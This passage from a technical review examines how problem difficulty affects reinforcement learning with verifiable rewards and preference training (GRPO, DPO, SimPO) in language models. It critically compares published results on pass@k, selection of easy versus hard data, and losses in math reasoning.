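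Dropping only easy problems, or only hard ones, gave at most 25.9%, slightly worse than no filter. One of these filters removed only problems where every answer was correct, which contribute no gradient, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The larger gain from dropping both easy and hard problems fits the variance argument. It shows that easy problems slowed learning, but even the unfiltered run improved on the starting model by 6 points.

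### How an update on one problem changes another

All problems share the same weights, so an update on one can change the model's answers to the rest. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, express this with a short formula. Training on answer $y$ to problem $x$ moves the weights by $\eta A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ the advantage. To a first approximation, the log-probability of answer $y'$ to another problem $x'$ then changes by

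$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

The dot product measures how similarly raising the probability of each answer would change the weights. A right answer $y'$ to a hard problem becomes less likely when training raises the probability of a right answer to an easy problem and their dot product is negative, or when training lowers the probability of a wrong answer to the easy problem and their dot product is positive. With invented values of 0.01 for $\eta$ and 20 for the dot product, the single failure with an advantage of −2.65 changes the log-probability of $y'$ by −0.53, which cuts its probability by about 40%.

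The other seven answers can cancel this. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if all eight answers are equally aligned with $y'$, the group has no net effect on it. Training does harm only if the easy problem's wrong answers are more aligned with $y'$ than its right ones are. This could happen if a method that usually fails on the easy problem is the one that works on the hard problem.

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "negative interference" for cases where learning some problems makes correct answers to others less likely. They used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, each base model wrote four answers to every problem. During training, they tracked the log-probabilities of the correct answers. Updates lowered these log-probabilities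 by increasing amounts as training went on. Average accuracy on four benchmarks kept rising, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 of the 500 steps and continued to fall.

They also argue that the losses follow a "winner-take-all" pattern, in which training strengthens solutions that were already likely and neglects the rest. This can happen even within one problem. Suppose the model gives one right answer a probability of 0.60, another right answer 0.05 and a wrong answer 0.35. An average policy-gradient step changes each answer's score by its probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward, here 0.65. The scores change by +0.21, +0.02 and −0.23. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.69, 0.048 and 0.26, so the second right answer has become slightly less likely despite receiving full reward.

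In one real example, Qwen models solved some problems by writing Python code and others by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, and the models gradually stopped using code. But code had initially been more accurate on Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, so abandoning it left the models unable to solve some Minerva problems they could solve before.

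In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, GRPO lowered the share of problems solved within a large number of attempts. As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues proposed SELF, which trains only on problems where the model's most probable answer is wrong and adds a penalty for forgetting the base model's answers. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, many attempts | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, many attempts |
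|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.0 | 67.6 | 11.6 | 66.9 |
| GRPO | 14.1 | 58.6 | 29.4 | 60.7 |
| SELF | 14.6 | 72.0 | 30.4 | 71.7 |

SELF avoided the loss, but it changes two things at once, and the penalty for forgetting might account for much of the benefit. The measurements of interference don't isolate the effect of easy problems either, because Nguyen and colleagues tracked the effect of ordinary mixed batches. A right answer can also lose probability to another right answer to the same problem, which does no harm.

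Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, compared the gradients of different problems using a small model. Problems that the model initially solved at least 10% of the time had very similar gradients, so learning one should help with the others. The model did not learn some harder problems during training, even though it occasionally got them right. Their gradients were much less similar to those of the other problems so, by the influence formula, updates on easy problems would do little for them.

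When Chen and colleagues trained only on the hard problems that the model had failed to learn, with 64 samples for each, the success rate still barely rose, so interference from easy problems can't explain the failure. They also found little sign that the gradients of wrong answers cancel those of right ones. They did not test whether training on an easy problem lowers the probability of right answers to a hard one, so Nguyen and colleagues' account could still hold for hard problems the model can learn.

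### The dispute over pass@k

Nguyen and colleagues were trying to explain a result from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

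In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell. For a Qwen model tested on Minerva, RLVR increased both the number of problems with a pass rate near 1 and the number with a pass rate of 0, as a winner-take-all effect would.

A model given hundreds of attempts might guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model rarely solved 25 of the problems, but it had written at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The trained model's answers were less varied, which explained only part of the gap between the two models. Sampling from the trained model more randomly, to match the base model's variety, helped a little, but it still did worse than the base model.

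Results on pass@k are mixed. *DeepSeekMath* found no change, and the later *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) found very little. On the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH, pass@256 fell from 69.1 for the base model to 68.3 after GRPO, about as much as it varies between training runs. On an easier benchmark it rose from 96.2 to 97.2. Zhou argues that the losses occur on problems the base model solves less than 10% of the time but can often solve within 256 attempts. At a pass rate of 1%, all eight samples in a group fail 92% of the time and give no training signal, while updates from easier problems keep changing the shared weights.

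Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and found that ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models with their method, in which a stronger model wrote solutions to 20 problems before each round of reinforcement learning. These problems were at or just beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve. This shows that a little outside help can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but not that reinforcement learning can do so alone. Yue and colleagues had likewise found that learning from a stronger model's solutions widened this range.

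*AuXSpec* (2026) reports the clearest counterexample, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what programs should do. After reinforcement learning, it solved 96.3% of about 300 test problems within 256 attempts, up from 85.7%. It solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved and failed only one that the starting model had solved. The paper also cites earlier work in which prolonged reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve most where the starting model was weak.

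Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. When it does, these comparisons can't show whether easy problems are the cause, because each one compares the model before and after a whole training run. Experiments that vary the mix of easy and hard problems test this more directly.

### Ray interference

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar conflict between tasks in reinforcement learning systems other than language models. The system learns its tasks one after another, with long plateaus in between, even though learning them together would be faster. This happens when progress on one task sets back another and the system learns slowly from tasks it does badly because it produces its own training data.

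Their simplest model has two tasks that share one parameter. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the pass rates and $v_i=p_i(1-p_i)$, the first pass rate changes over time at the rate

$$\dot p_1=2v_1^2-v_1v_2$$

The first term is what task 1 gains from its own training and the second is what it loses to task 2. The table gives this rate for two hard tasks, each paired with an easier one:

| Pass rate on the easier task | Hard task at 0.10 | Hard task at 0.01 |
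|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.0063 | −0.0023 |
| 0.95 | +0.0119 | −0.0003 |
| 0.99 | +0.0153 | +0.0001 |

An easier task at 0.50 sets back both hard tasks, one at 0.95 sets back only the harder of the two, and one at 0.99 sets back neither. In this model, the harm therefore comes from tasks the system is still learning and stops once they are saturated.

The theoretical model predicts a delay but no permanent loss, because both pass rates eventually reach 1. The delay can be long. When Schaul and colleagues simulated eight competing tasks, each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. The equations also describe average updates, as if the system could draw unlimited samples. A language model that draws eight samples per problem may never answer a hard problem correctly after its pass rate on that problem drops, in which case the delay lasts until training ends.

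The plateaus disappeared when the system was given correct answers to learn from, even though the tasks still conflicted. The same should hold for DPO on a fixed dataset, because a low success rate doesn't reduce the number of good examples the model trains on. Ray interference therefore gives more reason to expect harm from RLHF than from DPO.

### What a fading signal needs before it does harm

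If correctness is the only reward, training on an easy problem can harm performance on a hard one only if three conditions hold. The model must still sometimes get the easy problem wrong, the updates from the easy problem must make correct solutions to the hard one less likely, and the model must solve the hard problem too rarely to offset that effect. Saturated problems, which the model always solves, do not meet the first condition.

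Developers often reward more than correctness, however. Bae and colleagues also rewarded format and the language of the answer, so a group of right answers could still receive different scores. With a learned reward model, identical scores are unlikely even among good answers, and GRPO magnifies small differences when it divides by the standard deviation. If seven right answers score 0.90 and an eighth scores 0.89, the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, the same as if the eighth had been wrong. RLHF with GRPO can therefore keep changing a model at full strength on prompts it already answers correctly, by rewarding other features that still affect the score, such as tone or length.

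## Experiments that sort preference data by difficulty

Most experiments that compare easy with hard preference data find that the easy data produces better models. Nearly all of these experiments measure chat quality, usually with a judge model. Some researchers sort pairs by difficulty, while others sort prompts.

### Easy and hard pairs

Gao and colleagues took four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had completed SFT but no preference training. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback and a cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs called Argilla. They considered a pair easy if it had a low DPO loss under a model trained on other pairs. They then ran DPO in three ways: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50 or 60% in random order. They scored each trained model by the share of AlpacaEval 2 requests on which a reward model preferred its answer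 to GPT-4 Turbo's.

On UltraFeedback, training on the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. The easy pairs worked about equally well whether sorted or shuffled, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, not from the order of the easy ones. Keeping too few pairs also hurt, so the very easiest data was not enough on its own.

They then trained two of the models on the easiest half of UltraFeedback and tested them on standard benchmarks. They call this training method Selective DPO. The results below are win rates in percent. Arena-Hard uses more demanding requests and is also scored by a judge model.

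| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before DPO | 8.4 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B, all pairs | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, easiest half | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3-8B before DPO | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, all pairs | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, easiest half | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

Training on all pairs still improved both models considerably, so the hard pairs only reduced the gain. Gao and colleagues took the results for all pairs from an earlier paper and tuned only their own runs, so different training settings may explain some of the difference.

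A simpler measure of difficulty gives a similar result. The responses in UltraFeedback come with quality ratings from a language model. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a pair easy when its two ratings are far apart. They divided the dataset into three groups by this gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. The model did worse on AlpacaEval 2 as the gap got smaller.

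Another experiment used 2,000 training pairs whose two responses had identical ratings, so the label was nearly arbitrary. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7 to 2.7 when both responses were good and to 2.9 when both were bad. Mistral-7B's rose slightly, from 2.4 to 4.2 with good responses and to 3.3 with bad ones. Models seem to learn very little from such pairs, whatever the quality of the responses.

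*Less is More* (2025) also recommends pairs with large reward gaps. It combines the gaps from external reward models with the gap implied by DPO, because any single reward model makes mistakes.

Those mistakes make it hard to tell whether a small gap means that two responses are similar in quality or that the gap was measured badly. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores are correct by definition. Easier pairs consistently gave better results for reward models, DPO and GRPO, especially when the starting model was small. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth as much training. Easier pairs still gave better results when the reward estimates were noisy.

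### Easy and hard prompts

Xiao and colleagues sorted the prompts in UltraFeedback by the mean reward of the model's own answers. They ran DPO on the hardest quarter and on each of three random samples of the same size from the other three quarters. Each preference pair consisted of the best and worst of five sampled answers. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent and average answer length in characters. The rows for easier prompts are averages over the three samples.

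| Model and training prompts | Length-controlled | Raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 18.1 | 10.9 | 1,115 |
| + hardest quarter | 24.2 | 18.8 | 1,502 |
| + easier prompts | 29.5 | 32.1 | 2,112 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 14.7 | 1,594 |
| + hardest quarter | 26.0 | 23.1 | 1,718 |
| + easier prompts | 28.6 | 28.3 | 2,031 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 24.2 | 1,972 |
| + hardest quarter | 34.3 | 38.3 | 2,059 |
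| + easier prompts | 34.8 | 38.7 | 2,221 |

For the Tülu model, the three samples of easier prompts gave length-controlled win rates between 28.2 and 30.8. The gap of about 5 points between these samples and the hardest quarter is therefore larger than the variation among them. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap is less than half a point.

When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on each quarter separately, performance rose steadily from the hardest quarter to the easiest. Dropping the hardest quarter from the full dataset also helped slightly. The best result came from keeping only the easiest 30% of prompts, which raised the Tülu model's length-controlled win rate from 34.4 with all prompts to 38.9. A random 30% gave 33.5, so the smaller amount of data can't explain the gain. Keeping 10% or 50% gave worse results.

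Training on the prompts from easy to hard gave 33.8, no better than random order. Gao and colleagues found the same, but Pang and colleagues saw an improvement from sorting pairs by their rating gap.

Selecting easy prompts can mean selecting hard pairs, so this result is distinct from the one for pairs. Xiao and colleagues' easy prompts may have produced many pairs that Pang and colleagues would call hard, and the training still worked. Testing this would require sorting the same data by both prompt difficulty and pair difficulty, then training on each of the four combinations.

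### Results that favour hard data

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used a preference-trained model to compute the margin $\beta\Delta_w-\beta\Delta_l$ for every pair, then kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. On four datasets, including UltraFeedback, this selection beat five other selection methods, and it beat the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases.

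This conflicts directly with Gao and colleagues' result. A small margin means a high DPO loss, so apart from adjustments for response length, Qi and colleagues keep the kind of pair that Gao and colleagues discard.

The main difference is that Gao and colleagues compute the loss with a copy of the model they intend to train, while Qi and colleagues usually use a separate model. A pair that is hard for the separate model may be easier for the one in training. Gao and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking of the pairs, which worked less well than the larger model's own ranking. But they also found that different models learn pairs in similar orders, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

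Qi and colleagues justify their method by pointing out that DPO's gradient weight is largest when the margin is small. That argument applies to the model that measured the margin, but the model in training starts with the same weight on every pair. Small-margin pairs could still keep their weight for longer, though only if they are also hard for the model in training.

*When Data Is the Algorithm*, an audit of public preference datasets by Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), is sometimes a better guide to realistic training because it covers 14 benchmarks, including mathematics and code. The researchers trained models on each of five datasets with identical settings and had a language model rate the difficulty of every prompt. The language model rated most prompts medium or hard, and the researchers concluded that more challenging instructions lead to stronger alignment.

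Their evidence for that conclusion is weak. Medium and hard prompts dominated both the weaker and the stronger datasets, which also differed in size, subject and quality. HelpSteer, which barely improved a Llama model's average score (from 50.1 to 50.4), had a higher share of poorly written prompts and many pairs of similarly rated responses. This fits the view that small rating gaps give a weak training signal. Djuhera and colleagues then built a better dataset from all five by filtering on several criteria. Their difficulty filter removed only prompts rated "very easy", so the dataset's success provides little evidence about the choice between ordinary easy prompts and hard ones.

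The evidence for training on hard prompts is clearer in experiments with GRPO. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* ranks prompts by how well the starting model answers them. It finds that training on the hardest prompts produces the largest gains, up to 47%, and training on the easiest produces the smallest. Wibisono and colleagues favour easy pairs under GRPO too, so the choice of algorithm alone does not explain the disagreement.

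### Label noise

If hard pairs are often mislabelled, training on them could do harm simply because the labels are wrong. Djuhera and colleagues scored every pair with an independent reward model and found that it agreed with the label on only 70 to 80% of pairs in four of the five datasets, including UltraFeedback. The reward model makes mistakes too, so this does not mean 20 to 30% of the labels are wrong.

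Gao and colleagues' examples include some clear labeling errors among the hardest pairs. One prompt asks the model to add punctuation to a short phrase. The rejected response does so, while the chosen one adds a long, unrequested description of a ferry route. In the easiest pairs, the chosen response is a plain answer and the rejected one is full of giggling and bouncing.

To test for label noise, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs. Performance still dropped, but the test is limited because it reverses correct labels along with wrong ones. If 30% of those labels were wrong to begin with, swapping all of them would make 70% wrong. The result therefore suggests that most of the labels were right, but it doesn't show how much harm the wrong ones did. The drop from hard pairs was also larger on UltraFeedback, the noisier of the two datasets,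 as one would expect if label noise contributed to it.

A more selective test on UltraFeedback swapped the labels only on pairs where a reward model disagreed with them. This raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral-7B and 0.9 points for Llama-3-8B, far less than the 12.0 and 6.7 points from dropping the hardest half of the pairs. Label noise therefore seems to explain only a small part of the advantage of easy pairs. Wibisono and colleagues' result also supports this, because with an oracle, a small gap means that two responses really are close in quality.

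It also makes Qi and colleagues' result more puzzling. They rank pairs by the signed margin, so the pairs where the selecting model disagrees with the label come first. If that model disagreed with the labels as often as Djuhera and colleagues' reward model did, the selected 10% would consist entirely of such pairs. Training on them could work only if the label was right and the selecting model wrong in many of these pairs.

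### Model capacity

Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs require distinctions that a small model can't yet make. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs, sorted from easy to hard, and looked for the point at which performance peaked:

| Parameters | Share of pairs at the peak |
|---|---|
| 3 billion | 64% |
| 7 billion | 71% |
| 14 billion | 81% |

Each doubling in size adds about 8 percentage points. If the trend continued, a model with roughly 70 billion parameters could use every pair, but three sizes of one model family are weak evidence for this projection. Wibisono and colleagues also found that easy pairs had a larger advantage with smaller models. Gao, Xiao, Pang and their colleagues only trained models with up to 14 billion parameters, so their advice to drop hard data may not apply to the much larger models that leading developers train.

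Xiao and colleagues also attribute the small gap for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to its greater capacity. But it and the Tülu model are the same size and started from the same pretrained model. They differ in their later training, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been through a full round of it. The gap may therefore depend on how well a model already handles the prompts, which is affected by its training as well as its size.

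Xiao and colleagues tried to help the Tülu model with hard prompts by giving it better chosen responses. Picking the best of 20 samples instead of 5 did not help. Responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not help either, giving a length-controlled win rate of 34.4 in one version of the experiment and 26.1 in another, compared with 34.4 for ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the limit is the model, not the quality of the responses. However, the test with the larger model is hard to interpret because its responses differ from the Tülu model's in style as well as quality. In the version that scored 26.1, the trained model's answers grew to 2,659 characters, which suggests that it learned to write at length more than to answer well.

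Dropping hard pairs may harm a model that is already strong. In one experiment by Pang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 3.3 after Selective DPO, compared with 19.5 after ordinary DPO. A score that low looks more like a failed training run than an effect of difficulty, but it shows that the method doesn't work reliably with every starting model.

### Response length and the choice of judge

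Judge models tend to prefer long answers, and training on easy data often makes answers longer. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the Tülu model's raw win rate was 13.3 points higher after training on easier prompts than on the hardest quarter, but its length-controlled win rate was only 5.3 points higher. For Mistral, the gaps were 5.2 and 2.7 points. Length therefore seems to account for about half of the raw advantage or slightly more. The length correction is itself an estimate, so some effect of length may remain in the length-controlled gaps.

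Gao and colleagues ran their main comparisons with a raw win rate, without any correction for length. They acknowledge that Selective DPO favours longer responses, though in their benchmark results it kept a clear lead after the correction. Pang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1 as the judge and got very different results. The table gives the change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, in percentage points, from using only the easiest half of UltraFeedback instead of all of it:

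| | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Gao and colleagues | +6.7 | +9.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, Pang and colleagues | −0.5 | +13.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Gao and colleagues | +12.0 | +16.4 |
| Mistral-7B, Pang and colleagues | −1.2 | +0.8 |

With the newer judge, the length-controlled advantage disappears for both models. Small differences in training could also have contributed. Still, a benefit that changes this much when others repeat the experiment is a weak reason to discard half of a dataset.

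### What a model loses when hard pairs are dropped

Pang and colleagues argue that hard pairs still contain useful information, and that the problem is training on them with DPO. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, then runs SFT on only the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs. For Llama-3-8B, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 14.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4 for ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, which has more demanding requests, MixDPO's win rate was 16.6, compared with 20.4 for ordinary DPO.

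The method is also sensitive to the threshold that separates easy pairs from hard ones. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered the length-controlled win rate from 14.4 to 6.5, and raising it to 1.5, which sent about half the pairs to SFT, lowered the win rate to 3.8. This suggests that pairs of medium difficulty are useful for DPO. It could also mean that a long final SFT stage undoes the effects of DPO, since SFT on all the chosen responses without any DPO left the model worse than it started.

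Pang and colleagues chose SFT because they think likelihood displacement causes the harm from hard pairs. They tested this by removing pairs with high similarity scores on Razin and colleagues' measure. Keeping the 90% of pairs with the lowest scores gave a length-controlled win rate of 8.1, and keeping only the lowest 50% gave 6.2, compared with 9.4 for all pairs. These results don't suggest that displacement explains why hard pairs lower chat scores, though it can seriously damage refusals.

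For reasoning, it matters which skills the hard pairs teach. Gao and colleagues examined pairs near the 60% mark in their ranking of the Argilla data, where performance began to decline. The pairs were labeled correctly, and many involved complicated arithmetic or translation between languages such as Japanese and Filipino. One prompt was to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen response was correct, and the rejected one was too small by a factor of about ten.

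Anyone with a calculator can tell those two responses apart, but a 7-billion-parameter model struggles because it can't reliably do the sum. The choice between the answers is unambiguous even though the prompt is complex. Sorting by the model's own loss counts such a pair as hard, while sorting by quality ratings would probably count it as easy if the rater noticed the error. The two methods can therefore have opposite effects on the amount of mathematics in the training data, even though researchers describe both as selecting easy pairs.

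AlpacaEval 2 consists mostly of general requests, so it may not show the effect of removing hard mathematical examples. Gao and colleagues cite this removal as one reason Mistral-7B did much worse on GSM8K after Selective DPO, even though its chat score rose.

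## Experiments that measure reasoning after preference training

Several groups have trained models on preferences and then tested them on mathematics. Some models got much worse, while others improved. Training settings and the choice of loss function explain much of the difference. We don't yet know whether easy data contributes to the declines, because none of these groups compared training on problems the model usually solves with training on problems it usually fails.

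### Losses after training on chat preferences

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) proposed a preference method that resembles DPO but needs no reference model. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one by a fixed margin. To compare it with earlier methods, they trained four models on general chat preferences from UltraFeedback and then ran standard benchmarks. GSM8K scores varied the most between methods.

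The table shows GSM8K scores in percent. The base models had been trained only on example dialogues, while the instruct models were finished assistants from Mistral and Meta. ORPO is a preference method whose loss includes an SFT term on the chosen response.

| | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 |
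| Llama-3-8B, base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 64.6 |

The DPO run that lowered the Mistral base model's math score by 6 points nearly doubled its AlpacaEval 2 win rate. DPO also improved all four models' scores on tests of school science and common sense. Meng and colleagues single out ORPO as the method that preserved math performance, but it too lowered both instruct models' math scores by about 4 points.

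The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a large effect on reasoning scores. At a rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, SimPO raised the Llama instruct model's win rate from 26.0 to 44.6 and lowered its GSM8K score only from 78.5 to 77.0. Doubling the rate added another 9 points to the win rate but cut GSM8K to 57.4. The difficulty of the data can't explain this 20-point gap in GSM8K, since the two runs differ in learning rate.

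The starting score here is 78.5 instead of 68.7 because this test gave the model no worked examples in the prompt, while the earlier one gave it five. The trained model, which appears to be the same in both tests, lost 21 points on one and 13 on the other, so the size of a reported loss depends partly on the test format.

Gemma-2-9B, a stronger model from Google, did not get worse on GSM8K. It scored 87.4 before training, 88.5 after DPO, and between 87.4 and 88.3 after SimPO at three learning rates. The prompts again came from UltraFeedback, with new responses from Gemma itself. Those prompts are probably easier for Gemma than for Llama, since Gemma's win rate before training was about twice as high. If easy prompts caused the loss, one would expect Gemma's scores to fall more than Llama's. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

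Longer training can also harm performance. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, trained models for five passes through chat preference data and tracked their average accuracy on ten tests of language and reasoning. With DPO and SimPO, the change in accuracy depended heavily on $\beta$.

### Plain DPO on mathematics

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, found that plain DPO did badly even when trained on problems derived from GSM8K and MATH. Chat data may contain too little mathematics to maintain a model's skill, but that doesn't explain this result. For each problem, they sampled 32 solutions and scored every step with a process reward model, a network that estimates whether a step is correct. They then paired the four best correct solutions with the four worst incorrect ones. These pairs are easy in the sense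 that one solution is much better than the other.

The table compares plain DPO with their own method, in percent:

| | GSM8K before | DPO | Full-Step-DPO | MATH before | DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 | 70.7 | 81.4 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 78.5 | 62.3 | 82.0 | 32.6 | 23.4 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 86.4 | 87.3 | 87.9 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
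| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 88.3 | 27.3 | 89.3 | 53.9 | 20.0 | 55.4 |

In Xu and colleagues' table, Qwen2's MATH score falls from 53.9 to 20.0 after DPO. The table lists this change as −23.9, but the two scores differ by 33.9 points. The other differences in the table match the scores, and the text also gives an accuracy of around 20% after DPO, so the error is probably in the printed difference.

DeepSeekMath's gain of 0.9 points on GSM8K amounts to 12 of the 1,319 test problems, which is about one standard error. Qwen2's loss of 61 points is far too large to be chance. It looks more like a failed run, in which the model stops writing usable answers, than a gradual loss of skill, but accuracy alone isn't enough to tell the two apart. Qwen2 also did worse on unfamiliar problems, with its score on a Chinese university entrance exam falling from 33.0 to 8.8.

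Easy pairs alone do not explain these losses, because one of the four models had no loss and the new method improved all four using the same kind of pairs.

### Step-level training and an added supervised loss

Plain DPO lowers the probability of a whole rejected solution, including any correct steps before the first mistake. Step-DPO, an earlier method, avoids this by treating those correct steps as part of the prompt and training the model to prefer a correct next step to the wrong one. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, Step-DPO raised GSM8K scores by 0.1 to 1.9 points and lowered only one MATH score, by 0.8 points.

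Full-Step-DPO keeps whole solutions but weights their steps. If step $i$ has a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1, its weight is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\pm\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\pm\gamma r_j}}$$

with a plus sign in chosen solutions and a minus sign in rejected ones. Training therefore pushes hardest towards good steps and away from bad ones. The difference is small, however. With their setting of $\gamma=0.5$, no step can count more than $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ times as much as another in the same solution. In a rejected solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the weights are 0.20, 0.20, 0.29 and 0.30.

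Such mild weighting seems unlikely to explain a gap of 62 points between the two methods on Qwen2. Full-Step-DPO also makes the weights in each solution add up to 1, which may matter more because it removes an imbalance between long and short solutions. DPO in effect gives every step a weight of 1, so a rambling rejected solution with twelve steps can outweigh a chosen one with six, which is one of the conditions for likelihood displacement. Xu and colleagues write that their method turns back into DPO as $\gamma$ approaches 0, but it would still divide by the number of steps.

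Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used a simpler remedy. They sampled solutions from Llama-2-70B-Chat, paired correct ones with incorrect ones, and added a supervised loss on the chosen solution:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen solution, and $\lambda$ is set to 1. The table gives accuracy in percent after one round of training. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions.

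| | Before | DPO | DPO with added loss | SFT on chosen solutions | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 82.8 | 84.8 | 79.8 | 83.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 61.8 | 73.1 | 65.2 | 60.3 |
| MATH | 12.5 | 12.4 | 17.7 | 16.8 | 10.5 |

Plain DPO did not substantially degrade the original model, but improved it much less than DPO with the added loss term did. When applied to a model already trained on the correct solutions with SFT, plain DPO reversed about half of the SFT gains on GSM8K and all of them on MATH.

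The added loss matters most late in training. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's weight on the chosen solution, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. For a 200-token solution, the added loss has a constant weight of $1/200=0.005$, a tenth of DPO's initial weight. It exceeds DPO's weight once the margin passes about 2.9, and from then on training mainly reinforces correct solutions instead of suppressing wrong ones.

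The added loss also kept the chosen solutions from becoming less likely on GSM8K, which Pang, Yuan and colleagues suggest may explain its benefit. But the probability of these solutions is only weakly related to accuracy. Plain DPO made them less likely on GSM8K, yet accuracy rose by 6 points. On MATH it made them slightly more likely, and accuracy did not improve.

Adding a supervised loss can improve a model's math score but lower its score on other benchmarks. When Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO, the Llama instruct model's GSM8K score rose from 55.7 to 64.1, still below the original 68.7, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 53.7 to 41.4.

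### Why these datasets contain few saturated problems

Pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones removes problems that the model always solves. With 30 samples per problem, as Pang, Yuan and colleagues used for GSM8K, a problem with a pass rate of 0.99 has a 74% chance of producing no wrong answer and therefore no pair. As their model improved on the science questions, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000. They made sampling more random in later rounds, hoping to get more wrong answers.

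Across the three datasets, plain DPO helped least where the model started weakest. It raised accuracy by 5 points on ARC-Challenge and 6 on GSM8K but not at all on MATH, where the model initially solved only one problem in eight. If easy problems were the main cause of degraded reasoning, we would expect DPO to help least where the model started strongest. But the datasets also differ in subject and answer format, so these results can't establish whether easy problems are the main cause.

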